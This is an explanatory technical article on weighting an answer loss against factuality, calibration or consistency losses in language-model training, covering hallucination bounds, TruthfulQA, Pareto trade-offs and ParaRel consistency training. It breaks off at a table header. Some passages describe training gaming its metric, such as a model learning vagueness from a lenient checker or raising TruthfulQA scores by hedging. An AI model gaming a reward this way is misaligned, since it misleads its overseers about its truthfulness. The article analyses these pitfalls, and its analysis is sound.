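# Weighting an answer loss against a factuality loss: what it does to accuracy and truthfulness

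## The two losses and what they measure

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To write an answer it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so as to lower a score, the loss, which measures how far the output is from what the trainers want. Often the loss has a single ingredient: how much probability the model gives to a reference answer. Researchers who want fewer false statements sometimes add another:

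L = L_answer + λ · L_aux

L_answer, the answer loss, falls as the model gives more probability to the reference answer. L_aux, the auxiliary loss, rises when the output is false, inconsistent or overconfident. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the auxiliary loss counts when the two losses are added, and at λ = 0 the model learns from the reference answers alone. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) train models on a sum of this form, with an auxiliary loss that penalises high confidence in words stating poorly supported facts. What each term measures strongly affects whether training on such a sum makes a model more truthful and how many correct answers it loses.

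### Cross-entropy on one question

Suppose a weak model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.30, Sydney 0.60 and everything else 0.10. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token.) The answer loss is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the reference answer. If the reference answer is Canberra, the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the answer key wrongly lists Sydney, the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51.

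Training on the reference answer, Canberra, raises its probability and lowers the others, since all the probabilities must sum to 1. The loss falls to 0.11 when Canberra's probability reaches 0.90, and to zero when it reaches 1. As the probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit. At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6.

For longer answers the model predicts each token from the question and the reference tokens before it, and the loss averages over the tokens:

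L_answer = −(1/N) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t of the reference answer, and N is the number of tokens.

### Why a low answer loss does not guarantee truth

The formula has no term for whether the reference answer is true. If the answer key lists Sydney, the imaginary model starts with a lower loss than if it lists Canberra, and further training raises the probability it assigns to Sydney. People can check an answer key with some effort, but they can't check most of the enormous body of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text have no true/false labels.

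Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people write each answer, including the wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the passages answering the question give Canberra and 30% give Sydney. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that assigns 0.99 to Canberra, the correct answer, and 0.01 to Sydney has a higher average loss of 1.39.

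The answer loss also treats every word the same, whether or not it affects the answer's truth. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra is a quiet city founded in 1913". A model that splits its probability evenly between "quiet" and "leafy" has a loss of 0.69 at that word. A model that splits it evenly between 1913 and 1931 has the same loss at the year (treating a year as one token), even though 1931 would make the answer false and "leafy" would not.

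Cleaning the text would not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining produces false statements even from error-free data. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Mix valid texts with random plausible errors, half and half, and label a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

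error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ is a measure of miscalibration that cross-entropy training tends to keep small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can sort true ones from false ones it has never met, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right date. The classifier fails, so the model must generate errors. In a stylised setting the hallucination rate comes out at roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data, or higher: if 20% of birthdays appear once, expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals appear again and again, and real models rarely miss them.

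The bound applies only to models fresh from pretraining, and it constrains them only if they fit the text well. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its answer loss is very high. Later training can therefore remove falsehoods, but the model must then move away from the predictions that minimize cross-entropy on ordinary text.

### Factuality, consistency, calibration and faithfulness

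An auxiliary loss has to penalise something specific, but "fewer hallucinations" means different things in different papers. Factuality means that the model's answers agree with the facts, while consistency means that it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning. For example, a model that answers "Sydney" to every rewording of the question about Australia's capital is consistent but always wrong.

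Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplies. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how it differs from factuality. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which gives an earlier version of the proof above, explains this with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A model can give the wrong answer "Sydney" with 60% confidence and still be well calibrated, provided that about 60% of its answers at that confidence are right. The same paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice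 questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Later training can evidently damage calibration as well as improve it.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a "hallucination". Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. Under that definition, if a model's training data stop in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. Many other studies would count it as one, so hallucination rates from different papers are often not comparable.

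### Accuracy, abstention rate and hallucination rate

A second source of confusion is how accuracy is calculated. On a test of short factual questions, each response is right, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* calls these grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention lowers it just as an error does. OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for two of its older models show how much information a single number can leave out. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

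| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Both shares of wrong answers are called the "hallucination rate". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and its "truthfulness score" is by default the right-minus-wrong figure in the bottom row. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers only by the questions that the model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly. It reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all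 questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%), and comparing the 81% with a figure from *TruthRL* would make it look far worse than it was.

The narrower denominator is useful because it isolates how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, which has surprisingly little to do with its accuracy. In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, 8%.

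### TruthfulQA

The standard test of truthfulness in a broader sense is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest made a true but unhelpful remark about glass reflecting light. Lin and colleagues call errors like the largest model's imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given the training text, as Sydney was in the 70/30 example. Larger models, which fit the text better, were generally less truthful.

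An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" meets that standard, so the test scores informativeness separately. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. The gap is partly by design, because Lin and colleagues selected over half of the questions after discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right.

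Because human grading is slow, many papers report multiple-choice scores instead. An MC1 question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model scores a point if it gives the true answer the highest probability. An MC2 question has several true and several false answers, and the score is the total probability of the true ones divided by the total for all of them. If a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones 0.03 and 0.01, its MC2 score is 0.03/0.07, or 43%. On an MC1 question with the more probable true answer and the same false ones, it would score zero, because one false answer has a higher probability. Neither score requires the model to write anything, so training can raise the score by shifting these probabilities without much change in the answers that users see.

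The multiple-choice versions have a worse problem, which is that a model can often pick the true answer from the wording of the options alone. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, the benchmark's creators accepted that a model shown all the options could beat chance by picking the odd one out, because many false options paraphrase each other. They did not find that models were doing this to any great extent, but they released a version with one true and one false answer per question. The wording of these pairs also gives away the true answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on half of the answer pairs with the questions removed, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the rest. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached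 68.9%, where chance is 50%, using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

None of this proves that models exploit the cues when they can see the question, and "no" is often the right reply to a misconception, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. But the cues matter particularly for auxiliary losses, because a penalty that only made a model more likely to deny and hedge might raise its TruthfulQA score without teaching it any facts. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the six features do barely better than chance.

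Other critics question whether TruthfulQA measures the right thing. Bang and colleagues consider it saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they found wrong answers in the key. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *The MASK Benchmark* that it mostly measures knowledge. In their test, they ask a model a factual question neutrally, then again under pressure to lie, and compare the two answers. Models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Scores on TruthfulQA now rise with model size too, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. Its creators reply that they only meant it to cover a narrow aspect of truthfulness. That seems fair, and it means that a gain of a few points on MC1 or MC2 is, on its own, weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

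### Where the auxiliary loss enters

Developers can add an auxiliary term at three stages after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example questions and answers with the answer loss, and the auxiliary loss is added to it. If every example supplies an answer, the training data contains no case in which declining is correct. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on such data. Across four benchmarks without document retrieval, its abstentions fell from about 16% of questions to none, wrong answers rose from 61% to 79%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 22.7% to 21.3%.

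Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of itself. An auxiliary term can require a wider gap when the rejected response is false. The results depend heavily on who chooses the responses, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

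In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. There is usually no reference text to imitate, so a reward for correct answers replaces the cross-entropy term, and the auxiliary term becomes a penalty for wrong or overconfident answers.

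## What changing the weight does

Suppose again that the answer key wrongly lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, and let s be the probability that the model gives to Sydney. The answer loss is −ln s. An auxiliary loss of −ln(1 − s) penalises the false answer, and it falls as s drops. The weighted sum is

L = −ln s − λ · ln(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0, training pushes the model towards certainty that the capital is Sydney. At λ = 1 it settles at a probability of 0.5, and at λ = 3 at 0.25. No λ minimises both losses, because every change that lowers one raises the other.

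### The weight as an exchange rate

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for every adjustable number (parameter) in the model, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The step then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on a weighted sum settles where the gradient of the sum is zero, which means that

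∇L_answer = −λ · ∇L_aux

where ∇ stands for "gradient of". The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any small change that lowers the auxiliary loss by 0.01 raises the answer loss by 0.01 · λ. The weight is therefore an exchange rate. At λ = 3, training keeps reducing the auxiliary loss as long as each unit costs less than three units of answer loss.

The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of results that no available model can improve on one loss without doing worse on the other. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (Peitz and Hotegni, 2024), a survey, gives the balance of gradients as the basic condition for a point on this curve. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because training can also settle at a balanced point that another model beats on both losses.

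The exchange rate is in units of loss, and accuracy can stay the same when the loss changes. If a model's probability for Canberra drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the answer loss on that question rises from 0.05 to 0.22, but a model that always picks its most probable answer still gets it right. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer or an abstention becomes more probable than the right answer.

Equal steps in λ do not produce equal steps along the curve. In the Sydney example, raising λ from 0 to 1 halves s, while raising it from 9 to 10 lowers s only from 0.10 to 0.09. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, measured the same effect in a small language model that summarises Reddit posts. They trained it with RL on a weighted sum of rewards for summary quality and factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about 5.9 times the smallest. Adjusting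 the weights to the shape of the curve cut this to about 2.9, though the estimate is noisy. If a study finds little difference between three values of λ, they may all lie in a range where λ has little effect.

### When the gradients agree and when they conflict

If the answer key correctly lists Canberra, the two losses don't conflict. Both approach zero as Canberra's probability approaches 1, and λ affects only how fast this happens. Whether the auxiliary loss conflicts with the answer loss therefore depends on the data.

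Researchers measure agreement with the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports consistently positive and fairly high cosines between gradients from different wordings of the same task, although many individual parameters still receive opposing pushes. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the loss on a user's fine-tuning data with a loss that preserves safe behaviour. The cosine falls as the share of harmful examples rises, from 0.02 when the data are clean to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples are harmful and −0.16 when all of them are.

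A small step can lower both losses even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. For example, a model with two parameters might have an answer gradient of (3, 0) and an auxiliary gradient of (−1, 1), which have a cosine of −0.71. With λ = 1, the summed gradient is (2, 1), and a small step against it lowers the answer loss but raises the auxiliary loss. With λ = 5, the reverse happens. With λ = 2, the sum is (1, 2), and a small step against it lowers both losses. The same is true for any λ between 1.5 and 3. No weight can achieve this when the cosine is −1, because every small step that lowers one loss then raises the other.

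Yu and colleagues also regard conflicting gradients as harmless on their own. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, because a step then lowers the dominant loss less than expected and raises the weaker one more than expected. To prevent this, they remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the two-parameter example, this turns (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1), and a step against their sum lowers both losses. *GTA* (2025), which sums a supervised loss and an RL loss, uses a cruder method and drops the supervised gradient when the two conflict.

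Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, under certain conditions, training for calibration unavoidably conflicts with training for accuracy. They assume that a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy and that its more confident responses are more often right. Training can lower average confidence by moving probability away from the confident responses, but this lowers accuracy because those responses are the most likely to be correct. The proof depends on both rewards acting on the same tokens. When they applied the correctness reward to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the tokens stating a confidence, accuracy matched that of ordinary RL.

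### Why λ has no meaning without the scale of each loss

Multiplying the auxiliary loss by 10 and dividing λ by 10 leaves the total loss unchanged. If one team averages the answer loss over tokens and another sums it, the second team needs a λ 20 times as large for the same effect on a 20-token answer. A weight of 0.1 in one paper may therefore be a stronger penalty than a weight of 1 in another.

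Comparing the sizes of the two losses isn't enough to correct for this, because training responds to gradients. Adding 5 to a loss makes it larger but doesn't change its gradient. Some methods put the terms on a common scale before weighting them. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, so the meaning of a weight depends on that range. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) sets the weight through the training data instead of the loss formula, so a task with a weight of 0.3 supplies 30% of the examples.

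Normalising the rewards can cancel λ. GRPO, a common RL algorithm and the one Ma and colleagues start from, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all the sampled answers to a hard question are wrong and get the same reward for correctness. Their total rewards then differ only because of the auxiliary reward, so dividing by the standard deviation removes its weight, and a λ of 0.01 changes the model as much on that question as a λ of 1.

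### A result that no weight selects

Suppose that a developer can choose among three models:

| Model | Answer loss | Auxiliary loss | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

No model beats another on both losses, so all three are on the trade-off curve, but B is not the best choice at any λ. B has a lower combined loss than A only when 0.7 + 0.7λ is less than 0.2 + λ, which requires λ above 1.67, and a lower combined loss than C only when λ is below 0.6. As λ rises, the best choice changes directly from A to C at λ = 1.

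A graph with one loss on each axis shows why the jump happens. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Minimising the sum means moving the line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching a model. At λ = 1, A and C are both on the line where the losses add up to 1.2, while B, at 1.4, is above it. If B's losses were both 0.5, it would be below the line and would have the lowest weighted sum for every λ between 0.6 and 1.67.

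A trade-off curve is convex if it bulges towards the origin throughout, as it would with the improved B, and non-convex if it has a dent, as it does with the original B. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) sets out the classic result that weighted sums can reach every part of the curve only if it is convex. A dent makes λ hard to tune, because a small change can flip the model from one extreme to the other.

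Other selection rules can reach B. One requires an auxiliary loss of at most 0.8 and then picks the lowest answer loss, which excludes A and selects B over C. Peitz and Hotegni call this the ε-constraint method and note that the constraint usually makes the training problem harder. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum. With equal weights, the larger loss is 1.0 for A and C but 0.7 for B, so this rule selects B. It can reach every part of the curve, but the maximum has a kink where the two weighted losses are equal, which complicates gradient-based training.

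*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing between models at random. If a coin flip decides whether A or C answers each question, both losses average 0.6, which is lower than B's. Random mixing fills every dent in this way. However, the resulting system is sometimes careful and sometimes not, for no reason a user could see.

### Why a network's trade-off curve can have dents

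The losses themselves do not cause the dents in the curve. Cross-entropy is convex in the output probability, so the loss at the average of two probabilities is never higher than the average of their losses. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the reference answer give an average loss of 1.20, while their average, 0.5, gives a loss of 0.69. The penalty −ln(1 − s) is also convex. If training could set every output probability freely, averaging the probabilities of any two models would give a third model at least as good as their average on both losses, and the curve would have no dents.

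But training sets the parameters that determine the probabilities, and this property does not hold for parameters. For example, a network with two parameters, u and v, might give the reference answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). Both u = v = 2 and u = v = −2 give a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at u = v = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect at a larger scale. When they averaged the parameters of the models trained at the two extreme weights, the averaged models covered far less of the possible range of good results than models trained separately at each weight.

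The shape of the curve depends only on which pairs of losses the network can achieve, so the curve may have no dent even when the loss is non-convex in the parameters. Jiang and colleagues show an example of this hidden convexity in RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The problem is generally non-convex in the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. But it is convex in how often each situation and action occur together, so every point on the curve can be reached with some weight. Their proof assumes that each probability can vary freely, which is not true for a network with limited capacity.

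### What multi-task learning shows

The most detailed evidence on weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. Hu and colleagues analysed a very simple network with one shared linear layer and a separate linear output for each task. When the shared layer is too narrow to fit every task fully, the achievable results form several surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in the valley where these surfaces meet, which no weighting of the losses can reach.

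A test of this on robot-arm data used a network with a single shared unit to predict the torques of three joints. Training with 100,000 random weightings gave solutions clustered at the corners and along parts of the edges of the trade-off surface, where the network does well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest. Two algorithms that search for a direction that improves all the losses found balanced solutions in the middle.

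This result is less worrying for a sum of only two losses. With one shared unit, a weighted sum reaches every trade-off if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, so in this model a weighted sum can miss trade-offs only when there are at least three. No comparable result is known for large non-linear networks. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that, in a language-model alignment experiment with several objectives, giving one objective more weight in a sum did not reliably make the model best at it, and attributes this to non-convexity.

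Larger experiments have mostly favoured the plain sum. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They compared the resulting curve with the results of five specialised algorithms, including the one by Yu and colleagues. A fixed weighting matched every algorithm's result, and in most runs the algorithms barely changed their weights. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a larger model instead lowered both losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that even an unweighted sum matched or beat complex algorithms, given standard measures against overfitting.

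*AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums have a theoretical limit but work well in practice, and identifies finding the weights efficiently as the main open problem. That seems the better view for a developer with two losses, because a poor result is more likely to come from a badly chosen λ than from a dent in the trade-off curve.

### How a true-or-false verdict produces a gradient

So far the auxiliary loss has been a smooth function of the model's probabilities, but a fact-checker's verdict on a finished answer is not smooth. If the model writes "Sydney", the verdict is "false" whether Sydney's probability was 0.60 or 0.59, so a small change in the parameters doesn't change the verdict and the gradient is zero.

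One solution is to use a differentiable substitute, a quantity computed from the model's probabilities that tends to correlate with false statements. For example, Xu and colleagues penalize high confidence in poorly supported facts. Such a substitute gives a gradient at every step, but training may lower it without making the model's statements more truthful.

Alternatively, someone can attach the verdicts to fixed text before training. If "Sydney" is labelled "false", that label stays constant during training. It can add a smooth term such as −ln(1 − s) to the loss, or mark the response as the rejected one in a DPO pair. This method is stable and takes little compute, but the labels cover only the text in the dataset, so the model may make new, unlabelled mistakes as it changes.

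RL uses verdicts on the answers that the model currently gives. The verdict on one answer jumps between 0 and 1, but the expected reward, averaged over all the answers the model might give, changes smoothly with their probabilities. Its gradient is

∇(expected reward) = average of (R − R̄) · ∇ ln p(y)

where y is a sampled answer, R its reward, p(y) its probability and R̄ the average reward. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30, as before, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, R̄ is 0.30. Each time the model samples Canberra, the update raises its probability with a strength of 0.7. Each time it samples Sydney, the update lowers that probability with a strength of 0.3. The checker only has to return a verdict, and nobody needs to differentiate it. But the model has to sample the right answer sometimes. If it never produces Canberra, all the rewards are zero and it learns nothing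 from them.

Wrong verdicts distort this gradient. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proves, for an idealised objective, that the distortion is at most G · ε, where ε is the share of sampled steps on which the checker is wrong and G is the largest possible size of ∇ ln p. The distortion can approach this limit if the errors all push the gradient in the same direction. A checker that wrongly passes 5% of answers because they sound vague is therefore more dangerous than one that is wrong on a random 5%, because training will teach the model to be vague.

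### Cases without a trade-off

Spare capacity can remove a trade-off. In the networks that Hu and colleagues studied, once the shared layer has as many units as there are tasks, any weighting gives each task its own best loss. They argue that the same is true of sufficiently wide non-linear networks. In the translation experiments, larger models also had lower losses on both languages, but a trade-off remained. Capacity cannot remove the trade-off when minimizing the two losses requires contradictory answers to the same question. If the answer key lists Sydney and the factuality loss penalizes that answer, a model of any size can't minimize both.

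The two losses may also depend on the same knowledge. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned models on 100,000 examples of choosing the best chess move. Adding auxiliary examples about legal moves and the position after a move raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.6% to 22.6%. Tripling the number of best-move examples instead raised it to 22.2%. The one clear exception was an Olmo model trained on one way of writing the board, whose accuracy on the other fell from 15.2% to 7.7%.

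An auxiliary loss can also prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained 50 models on mixtures of ordinary next-token prediction and a loss for filling in hidden tokens. Giving the second loss 1/64 of the training did not lower the average score on tests of next-token prediction (26.9, against 26.1 without it). When the training text was repeated 128 times, the best mixture scored 19.1 and next-token prediction alone scored 9.4. Similarly, when Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, lowering one language's training loss raised the other's, but the test losses showed no such trade-off, and the same split of about 30 to 70 was best for both. None of these auxiliary losses concerned truth, so the results show only that a second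 loss can help the first.

Finally, the starting model may not be on the curve yet. In the two-parameter example, λ = 2 improved both losses even though the gradients conflicted, and the same can happen with a model that has more to learn from its training data. An improvement on both measures over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the auxiliary loss doesn't reduce accuracy. A fairer comparison is with a model trained for just as long at λ = 0 and tuned just as carefully. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates (the size of the training steps) made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a poorly tuned baseline can easily make it look as if an auxiliary loss doesn't reduce accuracy when it does.

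## Penalising different answers to the same question

A model asked for the capital of Australia in two different ways may answer Canberra once and Sydney once. At least one of the answers is false, and a program can detect the contradiction without identifying which. Disagreement between answers to paraphrased questions is therefore easy to penalise, because the penalty needs neither a fact-checker nor an answer key. However, the model can also avoid the penalty by answering Sydney both times.

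Recent models still contradict themselves. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Overall accuracy changed little from one wording to the next, but the models switched between right and wrong answers on as many as 23% of the questions. They often got a question right in at least one wording, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. Models are also inconsistent on logic questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent within 86.6% of the groups of reformulated questions and GPT-5.4-mini within 60.3%. Prompting them to reason step by step made almost no difference.

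### A loss on paraphrased blanks

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to the answer loss for disagreement between answers to paraphrases. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a programme's television network. A consistent model should name the same network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single correct answer, because different answers can both be correct for the others, as when a model names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one sentence and Bulgaria in another. The large version of BERT gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs overall, 92% for capitals and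 44% for owners.

The obvious penalty would count the pairs whose top answers differ. But the top answer is a discrete choice, so this count has no useful gradient, just like a fact-checker's verdict. Elazar and colleagues compared the full probability distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute KL(P‖Q), take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under P and under Q, then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by its probability under P. The result is zero if P and Q are identical, and it becomes large if Q gives very little probability to an answer that P favours. The two directions give different values, so the loss adds them:

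L_c = Σ [KL(Q_n‖Q_m) + KL(Q_m‖Q_n)]

Here Q_n is the model's prediction for pattern n, and the sum covers every pair of patterns for the relation. Suppose the model assigns Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 under one wording, but Canberra 0.3 and Sydney 0.7 under another. The two divergences are 0.19 and 0.18, so the pair adds about 0.38 to the loss. The pair would add nothing if the model assigned Canberra 0.45 and Sydney 0.55 under both wordings, or Sydney 1 under both.

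The total loss is

L = λ · L_c + L_MLM

L_MLM acts as the answer loss. It is BERT's ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy on hidden words. Elazar and colleagues computed it on the same patterns, which worked better than using Wikipedia text. They restricted the KL term to candidate answers for each relation, such as the cities in the data for birthplaces. Most of BERT's vocabulary could never be a sensible answer, and leaving those words out of this term helps preserve the model's other abilities.

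The same λ gives L_c more weight for relations with more patterns, because L_c sums over 190 pairs for a relation with 20 patterns and only one for a relation with 2.

### What the consistency term added

Elazar and colleagues trained the base version of BERT on three relations, used three others to choose λ from 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and tested on the remaining 25. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of facts the model gets right with one standard wording, and consistency is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

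| | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before this training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Both losses, KL over the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Without the answer loss | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Always the relation's most common answer | 24.4 | 100 | 24.4 |

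Training on both losses improved all three measures on relations that the model had not trained on. Accuracy rose 1.8 points over the original BERT, but training without the consistency loss gave 1.3 of those points, so the consistency loss added only 0.5. It added 3.1 points to consistency and 2.3 to the share of facts right in every wording. The significance test compares the model trained on both losses with the original BERT, so it doesn't show whether the extra half point of accuracy is more than noise.

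The last two rows show what the penalty does on its own. A rule that gives every question about a relation the same answer, the most common one, is perfectly consistent and right 24.4% of the time. BERT trained without the answer loss moved towards this kind of solution, because nothing in L_c makes the answer depend on the subject of the sentence, and it ended up less accurate than the rule.

The gains did not carry over to another task either. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned their more consistent BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but it did no better than ordinary BERT on the original questions or on paraphrases of them.

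Later work on ParaRel found other ways to raise consistency. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) first removed facts with conflicting answers, such as a games console listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. Going from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised the consistency of Meta's LLaMA models from 67% to 71% and their accuracy from 67% to 75%. Atlas, which looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% consistency and 80% accuracy with 330 million parameters.

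In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) designed an auxiliary loss that discourages the model from giving every subject the same answer. They hide the subject, as in "The official language of ___ is ___", and penalise the model for preferring any candidate answer. Together with extra training prompts, this improved accuracy and consistency on wordings the model had not seen.

### Noise instead of paraphrases

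Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, leave the question as it is and disturb the model instead. They add random noise to the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and penalise the model if its predictions change. The loss has three parts:

L = λ_ce · L_answer + (1 − λ_ce) · L_soft + λ_c · L_consistency

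L_answer is the usual cross-entropy, computed without noise. L_soft is the KL divergence between the model's slightly smoothed noise-free prediction and its prediction with noise. L_consistency is the KL divergence between two predictions with different noise. Khadangi and colleagues set λ_ce to 0.5 and λ_c to 0.1 in every experiment, so their results don't show how the weights affect accuracy. They compared the method with plain fine-tuning on the same 832 simple questions. The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ranges cover four noise settings for each small model and 20 for Mistral.

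| Model | MMLU-Pro, plain | MMLU-Pro, noise | GPQA, plain | GPQA, noise |
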